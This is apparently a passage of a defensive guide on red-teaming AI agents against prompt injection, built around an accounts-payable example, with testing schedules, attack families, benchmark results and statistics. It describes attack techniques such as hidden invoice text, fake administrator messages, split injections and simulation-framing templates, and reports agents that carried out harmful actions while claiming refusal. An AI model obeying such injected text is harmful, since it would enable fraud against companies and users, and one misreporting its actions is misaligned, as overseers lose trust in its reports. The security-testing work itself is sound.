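Suppose that in March testers hid a request in an invoice and model A ignored it every time. If the provider replaces the model in May, the March result may no longer hold, even though nobody at the company has edited any code and the change log is empty.

The refusal of the hidden request came from the old model's weights, the numbers it had learned in training. The code only passed the invoice to the model and had no rule for rejecting the request. Because the new model has different weights, it may be able to read pale text that the old one missed, or complete a chain of tool calls that the old one got wrong. It may also copy a supplier's link into the ticket where the old model would have paraphrased it, which would change what the clerk's browser displays. The company probably also adjusted its prompt and filters to suit the old model's behavior.

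The new model could equally be more resistant. The team can't tell which without testing, and ordinary quality scores are a poor guide. AIUC-1, AIUC's private standard for AI agents, suggests requiring approval for changes that move performance on evaluations by 10% in either direction. That is a reasonable threshold for quality. For security, however, a model that scores better on invoices may also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions, as Zhu and Yang's results on weaker agents suggest. The team should therefore retest whenever the model changes.

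When the model version changes, a passed test expires if its result depends on the model. Other results, such as whether the database lets model B's account edit supplier records, remain valid. Testers should therefore mark each result as dependent on the model or independent of it.

For this to work, the company has to know when the version changes. It should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one, log the version used in each run, and ask for a contract term that requires notice of version changes. AIUC lists providers' duties to give this notice among the evidence a financial institution might keep.

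### Rules that set an interval

PCI DSS is the security standard for organisations that handle payment-card data. Version 4.0.1 requires an internal penetration test at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications, according to WithPCI's reprint, *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* lists the same terms for external tests. Service providers that use network segmentation to isolate card data must test the segmentation at least every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

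These requirements don't make clear whether a new language model is a significant change. A company subject to the standard should write down its own answer.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial entities such as banks and insurers. *Digital operational resilience testing*, from Austria's financial regulator (FMA), summarises the timetable. Critical systems and services are tested at least once a year, with further tests after larger changes or incidents. Entities classified as critical can also expect a threat-led penetration test every three years, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target them.

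Article 26, reprinted in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires threat-led tests only of institutions that the authorities have identified, and exempts microenterprises and certain other entities. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the criteria for identifying institutions. The authority may ask an institution to test more or less often than every three years. The test must run on live production systems, so a campaign on copies, like the one planned for accounts payable, would not satisfy Article 26.

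AIUC-1 sets the shortest interval of these three. In its release of 15 July 2026, AIUC recommends adversarial testing at least quarterly, including prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. It separately requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months. The standard applies only to companies that choose certification or promise it to a customer. AIUC issues the certificates and discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance. Its submission gives no evidence that testing every three months works better than every six.

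The Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for AI applications also include a twelve-month interval, but it applies to independent audits, not red-teaming.

A manufacturer that pays its suppliers by bank transfer probably falls under none of these intervals. It would have to choose its own.

### Rules that ask for security or testing without an interval

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* concludes that such systems need adversarial testing. This is an interpretation by a company that sells security testing. Article 15 sets out the qualities a system must have but doesn't specify a testing interval. The duty to comply falls mainly on providers, the companies that put a system on the market. The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not paying suppliers.

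Older compliance calendars have the wrong dates for these duties. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

NSA (2026) announced the joint guidance on agents on 30 April, and CISA (2026) followed on 1 May. The agencies recommend regular security assessments, including penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed at agents' behaviour, but don't define "regular". ASD (2026) repeated the recommendation in July in similarly general terms. The guidance isn't binding by itself, although a customer or regulator could refer to it.

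The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A process that drafts payments is hard to fit into that category, even if a clerk approves them. A company that runs one anyway should record who accepted the risk, because a testing schedule doesn't resolve the agencies' objection.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks but does not set a testing schedule. AIUC lists NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative among the sources for its submission but does not attribute a testing interval to it.

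### An illustrative three-tier schedule

The schedule below is an example, and no standard prescribes its numbers. It relies on a regression suite, a set of automated tests built from past successful attacks, which the team reruns after every change. The last column counts only testers' time.

| Tier | Automated tests | Human-led campaigns | Tests after a trigger | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
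| Top | Every night and before each change goes live | One full campaign of 15 person-days and three short ones of 5 | Six, at 2 person-days each | 42 |
| Middle | Every week and before each change goes live | One of 8 person-days | Four, at 1 person-day each | 12 |
| Bottom | After a change of model | None | One half-day, plus a half-day yearly check of the tier | 1 |

A company with 4 workflows in the top tier, 12 in the middle and 24 at the bottom would need 336 person-days of testing a year, or about one and a half full-time testers. This figure depends heavily on which property decides the tier. If a rule based only on outside text put 20 workflows in the top tier and left the other 20 at the bottom, the company would need 860 person-days. It would probably then make every campaign shallower, including the one for accounts payable.

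**Accounts payable.** The irreversible-loss rule puts this workflow in the top tier. In January, the testers spend 15 person-days on all eight paths. In April, July and October, they spend 5 days each time on the paths that have changed most or come closest to failing. The six triggered tests might follow new versions of both models, a redesigned approval screen, the departure of a clerk, a new free-text field for suppliers and a newly published way to hide text in a PDF.

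The flood test belongs only in the January campaign. At the usual two minutes each, 200 extra drafts would take 6 hours and 40 minutes of the clerks' ten hours, and the table doesn't include that time.

If a trigger test fails before a change goes live, the change waits. A failure in the live process needs a repair deadline based on how severe the failure is.

**An internal summariser** uses a model to turn staff meeting notes into a summary for the employee who asks for it. It has no tools, and only staff can write the notes. It scores 1 point, for access to ordinary business records, and goes in the bottom tier. Once a year, somebody spends half a day checking that this description is still true, since staff may, for example, have started pasting customers' emails into the notes.

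Now suppose the IT department connects the summariser to a shared mailbox. Anyone can write to its input, so the total rises to 3, which is still in the bottom tier. But if the page that displays the summary also loads images from the web, the workflow has all three parts of the trifecta, and the second rule moves it to the middle tier. It then gets a human-led campaign before the mailbox connection goes live.

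### Continuous automated tests and human-led campaigns

Automated testing can keep up with frequent changes to a workflow. A team that changes its prompts every week can't call in testers each time, but it can run several hundred stored attacks overnight and stop a release if an old one works again. Automated tools can also vary their attacks. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend evaluating an agent's capabilities continuously throughout development. In the agentic AI addendum to its technical standard, the Australian Government describes continuous evaluation as essential.

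On this view, a yearly campaign is an expensive way to learn about a configuration that will soon change. This is a strong objection to relying on campaigns alone. If the accounts payable process changes once a month, the January result describes the current process exactly for only about a month.

Human testers are useful because an automated test checks only for outcomes someone has already defined. A program can send a thousand versions of the hidden invoice text and look for the test account number in the ticket. It won't detect that the clerks have begun confirming new accounts by replying to the supplier's email, which lets the attacker confirm the fraud, but a tester who spends a morning with the clerks might. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly say that risks in whole systems often come from the way people, models and tools interact rather than from a flaw in one component. They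 also warn that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. A nightly suite that reuses the same invented suppliers and mailbox is easier to recognise as a test than a campaign designed to look like ordinary business.

The public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran gives some support to the case for human testers, since participants found successful attacks on all 13 models. But it didn't compare human testers with automated tools on the same business process, and neither AIUC nor the joint guidance gives figures for that comparison. A company can collect its own by recording whether the nightly suite or a person found each problem first. If testers find nothing new in the human-led campaigns on accounts payable for two years, the company could reasonably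 drop one of the short campaigns. If they keep finding new attack paths, they should add each one to the suite and look elsewhere in the next campaign.

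## Testing the places where outside text enters

An entry-point test checks whether text from an outsider can change what a model does. One example is the first accounts-payable path, in which an invoice contains a hidden request to change the supplier's account number.

### Building one test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose an entry point that an outsider could really write to. The testers email the invoice to the test mailbox from an outside address. If they pasted its text straight into model A's input, they would skip the program that extracts text from PDFs, which may drop pale text.
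2. Set a harmless goal that leaves a trace. Here, the goal is for a test account number to appear in the ticket as the supplier's new account. The visible part of the invoice shows a different number.
3. Place the text. The testers add it to an ordinary test invoice, change nothing else and keep a copy of the file.
4. Run the normal task. Model A receives its usual instructions and summarises the invoice.
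5. Check two things: whether the test number reached the ticket, and whether model A still recorded the right supplier, amount and due date.

A test proves little if the attacker has powers no outsider would have. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an automated attacker, trained at OpenAI, that may change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. For example, it can rewrite part of a web page but not the search tool that fetches the page. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules.

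The attack's goal should resemble the work the model already does. Getting model A to write a poem would be easy to detect, but it wouldn't show whether model A would copy a false account number. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, the target actions were related to the agent's current task. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to look for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

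The wording of the normal task also affects the result. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested five types of attack on agents that use business software such as Gmail and Salesforce. Two types tried to make the agent do more with its tools than the user had asked. They succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model, because the user's request set explicit limits, such as updating only the description. Testers who make a vague prompt more specific before the test may therefore measure a safer process than the one the company runs.

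### Reading the result

The two checks give four possible results:

| | Model A did its task | Model A did not do its task |
|---|---|---|
| **The test number reached the ticket** | The ticket looks normal but contains a false account number | The attack worked, but the faulty ticket may attract attention |
| **The test number did not reach the ticket** | The process resisted this attempt | The text disrupted the work, or a filter blocked the invoice |

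A test that checks only for the account number would count the last result as a success for the defence. But a defence can greatly reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this with tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them with no filter, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard, two programs that scan incoming text for injections.

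If the attack fails, the testers should find out whether model A ever received the hidden text. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that checks this after each failure. It tries another location if the agent never read the injected text, and changes the wording if the agent read and rejected it. In accounts payable, the testers can check the log of model A's input. If the PDF program dropped the text, they have learned nothing about model A, and the same attack might work after a software update.

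Testers should check the ticket and the database to see what the model did, because its own account is unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their final answer, so a tester who read only that answer would have recorded a refusal.

Some goals are hard for a simple program to check, such as whether a summary misleads the clerk, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. When Dingeto and Leeney had a second model re-judge 178 attempts, its verdict on whether harm had occurred matched the first model's in 92% of them. But such judges can be fooled. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, an automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. A person should read every apparent success and a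 sample of the failures.

### Families of injected text

Early injections told the model to ignore its instructions. Many newer ones claim authority by imitating a system message, a company policy or a note from an administrator. Others imitate the model's own reasoning, which exploits the role confusion that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured with their probe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper, direct injections of this kind succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

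Another kind of injection presents the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. Nasr and colleagues used this approach against prompt sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the outside text. Repeating the request doesn't help much when the injected text appears to support that request.

The family of attacks most relevant to accounts payable exploits details that the user left unspecified. In an example from Dingeto and Leeney, a user asks an agent to email a summary to a customer's account owner, but a note in the customer's record gives a false address for such summaries. The agent sends the summary as asked, but to the attacker. A false account number on a genuine invoice works the same way.

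Attackers can also split an injection into several harmless-looking pieces. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, an email adds a to-do item to update an emergency contact, a Slack message adds one to pay a deposit to that contact, and a calendar note asks the agent to work through the list. A filter that inspects each message separately may find nothing wrong. Injected text can also be part of an image. GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included a false web address for sending data out. Many suppliers send scanned invoices, so the accounts-payable tests should include images.

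Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition entries into 27 strategies. Imitated reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, followed by requests to suspend safety checks at 4.1% and promises or threats at 4.0%. These differences are too small to justify testing only the most successful strategy, especially since participants chose freely where to focus their effort.

### Fixed lists, human testers and adaptive attackers

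A fixed list of past attacks, such as a regression suite, shows when an old weakness has returned, but the attacks don't change when a defence blocks their wording.

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed text, scored the system's response and revised the most promising attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

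The table shows part of their results on AgentDojo. The fixed attack used a single standard template. The adaptive attack used a language model to rewrite the text, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. Each cell gives the fixed attack's success rate, then the adaptive attack's.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% |
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% |
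| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% |
| Protect AI | Scans for injections | 15%, 90% | 0%, 81% |
| PIGuard | Scans for injections | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% |
| PromptGuard | Scans for injections | 26%, 94% | 0%, 75% |
| Model Armor | Scans for injections | 28%, 90% | 0%, 56% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% |

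The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. A company that ran only the fixed attack might wrongly conclude that the model was secure. When the adaptive attack worked, it usually needed few attempts, with a median of between 13 and 110 depending on the model and the defence.

These results don't cover every kind of defence. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, because their attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for agents at the time. Two of the twelve defences were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, which is a different problem from stopping an injection hidden in an invoice.

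Human testers did better than the automated search in this study. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

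GPT-Red gave a different result nine months later. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 and trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models improve by competing. The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and complete their original task. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues added more defenders to make it look for each one's weaknesses.

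GPT-Red can draft an attack, try it on the target, read the response and revise the attack. OpenAI tested it on a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or types of attack it would never consider. The test didn't measure the ability to find new scenarios, because its scenarios were set in advance.

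GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After receiving a description of the system and practising on a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It used false metadata to make a message appear to come from an administrator. Practising on the simulation was enough to find an attack that worked on the real system, which supports testing accounts payable on an accurate copy.

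OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, but other companies can build a simpler version of the same loop. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this work, roughly matched the human testers with a single attempt and did much better when it could try its drafts on the target. On ten further data-theft tasks, it kept up with GPT-Red on the easier ones but stalled on the harder ones. OpenAI has used automated attackers on its own products since at least December 2025, when its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using them to find and fix weaknesses in a browser agent before criminals exploited them.

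Much of the benefit of automation may come from repeated attempts. Dingeto and Leeney compared a single attack text with several unrelated attempts and with attempts that used feedback. Retrying raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points and feedback added another 8.3, but with only 96 cases, they couldn't rule out that feedback made no difference. So a small team could start with varied attempts and add feedback for the paths where those fail.

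### Current success rates

In the competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools, as the accounts-payable models do, were more vulnerable on average (4.8%) than agents that wrote code (2.5%).

Most scenarios required the attack to stay out of the agent's final answer, which lowers these figures considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the requirements for the answer. In accounts payable, a false account number matters even if model A mentions something odd in the ticket, because a hurried clerk may not read the comment. Testers should record the harmful action and its concealment separately.

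Dziemian and colleagues also took successful attacks from the competition, 2,679 in all, and reran them on other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A fixed list built only from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

AgentRedBench includes 215 scenarios across 24 business applications. Without a filter, the attack success rate across eight models ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney chose the scenarios from 1,731 candidates, keeping only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. They acknowledge that this inflates the rates and say that the ranking of the models matters more than the rates themselves. The paper also introduces their own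 filter, which looks more useful when the rates without it are high.

DTap simulates more than 50 systems, including email, calendars and PayPal. In its workflow tasks, indirect attacks succeeded between 7.2% and 65.9% of the time, depending on the agent. The software around the model made a large difference. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.1% of these tasks with OpenAI's toolkit, but in only 26.1% with the OpenClaw agent framework. A company therefore can't judge how secure its workflow is from the model alone.

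Two features of DTap limit how well its figures apply to accounts payable. Some attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools or its stored instructions, which a supplier normally can't do, and these attacks succeeded more often than those through emails and documents. Chen and colleagues also developed the attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1 and then replayed them on the others, so they may work better against related OpenAI models than against Claude or Gemini.

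In July 2026, OpenAI published its own results for GPT-5.6, the newest figures from a developer. The model resisted every human attack in a saved set from the competition. Against strong GPT-Red attacks and types of task kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. The perfect score on the saved attacks was therefore a poor guide to how the model handled harder ones. GPT-5.6 had also trained on other GPT-Red attacks, so an unrelated attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

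### Why these rates can't be compared

The percentages measure different things:

| Evaluation | Source of the attacks | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | People who saw the conversation and knew the target action | Attempts that succeeded, usually with concealment | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Dingeto and Leeney | Claude Haiku 4.5, with up to five attempts per scenario | Scenarios with at least a partial success | 32% to 81% |
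| Chen and colleagues, workflow tasks | Attacks developed on another agent and replayed | Tasks in which the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal | 7.2% to 65.9% |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red, with repeated access to the target | Attempts that succeeded on a copy of the competition | Below 4% |

The same attacks can produce very different failure rates depending on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of the competition's attempts, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results, or 35%. The scenario rate also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts would break a scenario 41% of the time.

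Competitors could also see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real supplier would have to guess much of this, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit for attacks that involve only one exchange.

For accounts payable, it is useful to compare two versions of the company's own process, testing both with the same entry points, goals and number of attempts. The team can use published success rates to choose attacks to try, but not to predict how often those attacks will work on model A.

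### Attacks outside the laboratory

The head of accounts payable might object that most known cases are demonstrations. Dingeto and Leeney cite two prominent examples, both from security researchers. In 2025, Aim Labs showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user doing anything. In 2024, Michael Bargury used a poisoned document and Copilot's search tools to extract passwords and other credentials from a company's systems. The attack on the live vending machine was also a test, run by OpenAI itself.

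The objection is partly right. Demonstrations and high benchmark success rates show that an attack can work, but not how often criminals use it. The phishing emails that Barracuda found are better evidence of criminal intent, but they don't show how many AI assistants followed the instructions in them.

A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, however, because a successful injection can produce an answer that looks normal to the user. A company that sends a payment to a fraudulent account may also record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, without checking whether hidden text influenced the model.

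Attackers can also reuse each other's work. In the competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In each attack, the participant told the model that it was inside a simulation with its own controls. Criminals who obtained a template like that could use it without having the skill to invent it.

The company can collect some evidence of its own by searching a year of stored invoices for text invisible to a human reader, such as white type on a white background. Some matches will be harmless leftovers from invoice templates, so a person needs to read them. If the search finds no injections in 50,000 invoices, the team could reasonably spend less time on hidden text. It would still need the other entry-point tests, because the search would miss a visible request to change bank details.

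## How many attempts to run and how to read the results

One failed attack is weak evidence that a workflow is safe, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. The software usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model calculates. A different word early in the ticket can change everything model A writes after it. Ten runs of the same invoice might produce the correct account number nine times and a false one once.

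A conventional software flaw usually gives the same result every time, so security testers are used to reproducing it once and moving on. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, advises them to retry prompt injections several times, log every input and output, and record the conditions under which an attack worked.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

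Suppose an invoice with a hidden request has probability p of getting a false account number into the ticket on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a tester who tries once will see the attack fail 98% of the time. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.98^50 chance of succeeding at least once, or about 64%. An attacker who sends one invoice per working day will make those 50 attempts in ten weeks.

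The formula holds only if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Anthropic points out in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If each failed invoice had a 5% chance of getting the sender blocked for good, an attacker with unlimited attempts would succeed before being blocked only 29% of the time. Testers should therefore record whether a failed attempt leaves anything a clerk would notice.

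*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reports an early measurement. CAISI staff took five harmful tasks, such as sending a login code to a stranger, and tried each attack 25 times on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. That model is now old, but newer ones show the same pattern at lower rates. On a benchmark that builds on Dziemian and colleagues' competition, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% within 15, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3.1% to 20.0%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, without extra safeguards on its own models, but its competitors' public services may have had some.

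Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attackers' success rate rose with the number of attempts.

### When independence fails

The table compares measured success rates with the rates the formula predicts from the average success rate for a single attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

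| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, probably because each average combines easy scenarios with hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the formula works for a single problem but not for an average over problems with different success rates. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy scenarios, and after that the average can rise only as attempts succeed on the hard ones.

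Running more attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack X works 4% of the time on every invoice layout, while attack Y works half the time on one layout in ten and never on the others. After one attempt per layout, Y is ahead, with 5% of layouts broken to X's 4%. After 50 attempts per layout, X has broken about 87% and Y only 10%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports such reversals for jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model.

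Repeating a prompt also helps less than trying a new one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated from tests on a very small model that ten varied prompts would succeed 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ten copies of one prompt.

Feedback can instead make the formula's estimate too low. *IterInject* (2026) describes an attacker that revises its text after each failure. Across 992 cases on four models, the first try worked in 19 cases (1.9%), and revision raised the total to 635 (64%). At a constant 1.9% per try, reaching 64% would take about 53 tries, but the successful attacks needed only three on average.

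Researchers have tried to predict the results of many attempts from a few, but they disagree about how success increases with the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes an earlier claim that success follows a simple power law, and it assumes a different spread of difficulty across prompts. If the threat model allows a supplier 50 invoices, it is safer to run 50 attempts on at least some scenarios than to run five and extrapolate.

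### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

A success rate from a test is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. If the team repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples and low rates. For x successes in n attempts, its limits are:

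(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

Five successes in 50 attempts give a rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. Twenty in 200 give the same rate and an interval of 7% to 15%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many attempts.

If no attempt succeeds, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives that result a 5% chance is about 3/n. After 50 failures, the true rate could therefore be as high as 6%, and at that rate an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

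A team can use the same rule to decide how many attempts to run. If an attack works 2% of the time, the team needs about 150 attempts (3/0.02) to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Stricter goals quickly require many more attempts. If the head of accounts payable will accept at most a 10% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 50 tries, each try must succeed no more than 0.21% of the time. The testers would need more than 1,400 attempts without a success to support that claim, and even then it would cover only the kinds of attack they tried.

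### Errors by automated judges

These intervals assume that the team counted the successes correctly. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, a language model classified 19.6% of the attack runs as successful, while a set of fixed rules classified 15.4% of the same runs as successful. Rules can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, and a model may count an action that the agent only discussed, so the gap doesn't show which method was more accurate.

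False alarms do the most damage when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 1% of failures. It will flag about 9 real successes and 10 false ones, so the reported rate of 1.9% is nearly double the true rate. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here q is the share of all attempts that the judge flagged, s is the share of real successes it flags, and f is the share of failed attempts it flags by mistake.

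To estimate s and f, a person has to label some attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Missed successes are harder to find than false alarms. If a person checks 100 of the 981 attempts that the judge marked as failures and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. That would mean about 29 missed successes, more than the number the judge found.

Most of the accounts-payable tests need no judge, because a program can search the ticket and the supplier record for the test account number.

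### Attempts, scenarios and paths

An attempt is one run. A scenario combines one normal task with one attacker's goal, such as summarising a particular invoice while the attacker tries to change the account number. One path may include many scenarios.

In a test of Claude Opus 5 on graphical computer use, Anthropic made 200 attack attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The overall success rate was 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of the successes came from one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. The 0.54% figure would greatly understate the risk for a company whose workflow resembles that scenario.

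The success rate per attempt and the success rate per scenario can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added programs that check tool results for injections, the share of coding attacks on Claude Mythos 5 that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The unit also determines how much a perfect score proves. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted all ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. Ten attempts in one scenario provide much less information about other scenarios than one attempt in each of ten scenarios. For the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break in ten attempts, the sample size is therefore 129 and the upper limit is 2.3%. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper limit of 0.23% on the success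 rate per attempt.

The same mistake can make an ordinary interval too narrow. Suppose testers run ten invoices 20 times each, and two of them fail every time. Counting 40 failures in 200 attempts gives an interval of 15% to 26%. But if the team wants to know how many other invoices would fail, its sample is only ten invoices, two of which failed, and the interval is 6% to 51%. The team would learn more from running 200 different invoices once each.

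An average failure rate across paths can hide the one path that needs fixing. If seven of the eight accounts-payable paths never fail and the eighth always does, the average is 12.5%, the same as if every path failed one time in eight. But in the first case, an attacker who finds the weak path succeeds on the first try.

Averages also don't reflect the size of the harm. NIST's average of 57% covered both sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The results should therefore list each attack path separately, with the harm it leads to. Developers' overall scores should be broken down the same way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on one benchmark was in graphical computer use.

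### The PIPETTE study and duplicate attacks

Developers often collect attacks that worked and train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection produces a safer model, using two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

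He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning. They attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen in training and recorded the worst result for each. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's task in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, on which simple attacks had already hijacked the original model.

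The 95% intervals are about 33% to 63% for the PISmith copy and 16% to 43% for the RL-Hammer copy. Their overlap doesn't settle whether the two rates differ, because separate intervals treat the results as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks, and both copies faced the same 40 tasks.

Shared tasks call for a paired test, such as McNemar's. It ignores every task on which the two copies had the same result and asks whether the remaining tasks split more unevenly than coin tosses would. He and colleagues published only the totals, so outsiders can't run the test, but the totals limit what it could show:

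- If the PISmith copy failed all 11 tasks that the RL-Hammer copy failed, the split is 8 to 0. Two equally vulnerable models would produce a split that uneven only 0.8% of the time.
- If the copies never failed the same task, the split is 19 to 11, which chance would match or exceed 20% of the time.

The result would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the RL-Hammer copy failed at most two tasks that the PISmith copy resisted. Even a clear result would apply only to these two trained copies, because training is partly random and another run on the same collections could produce a different gap.

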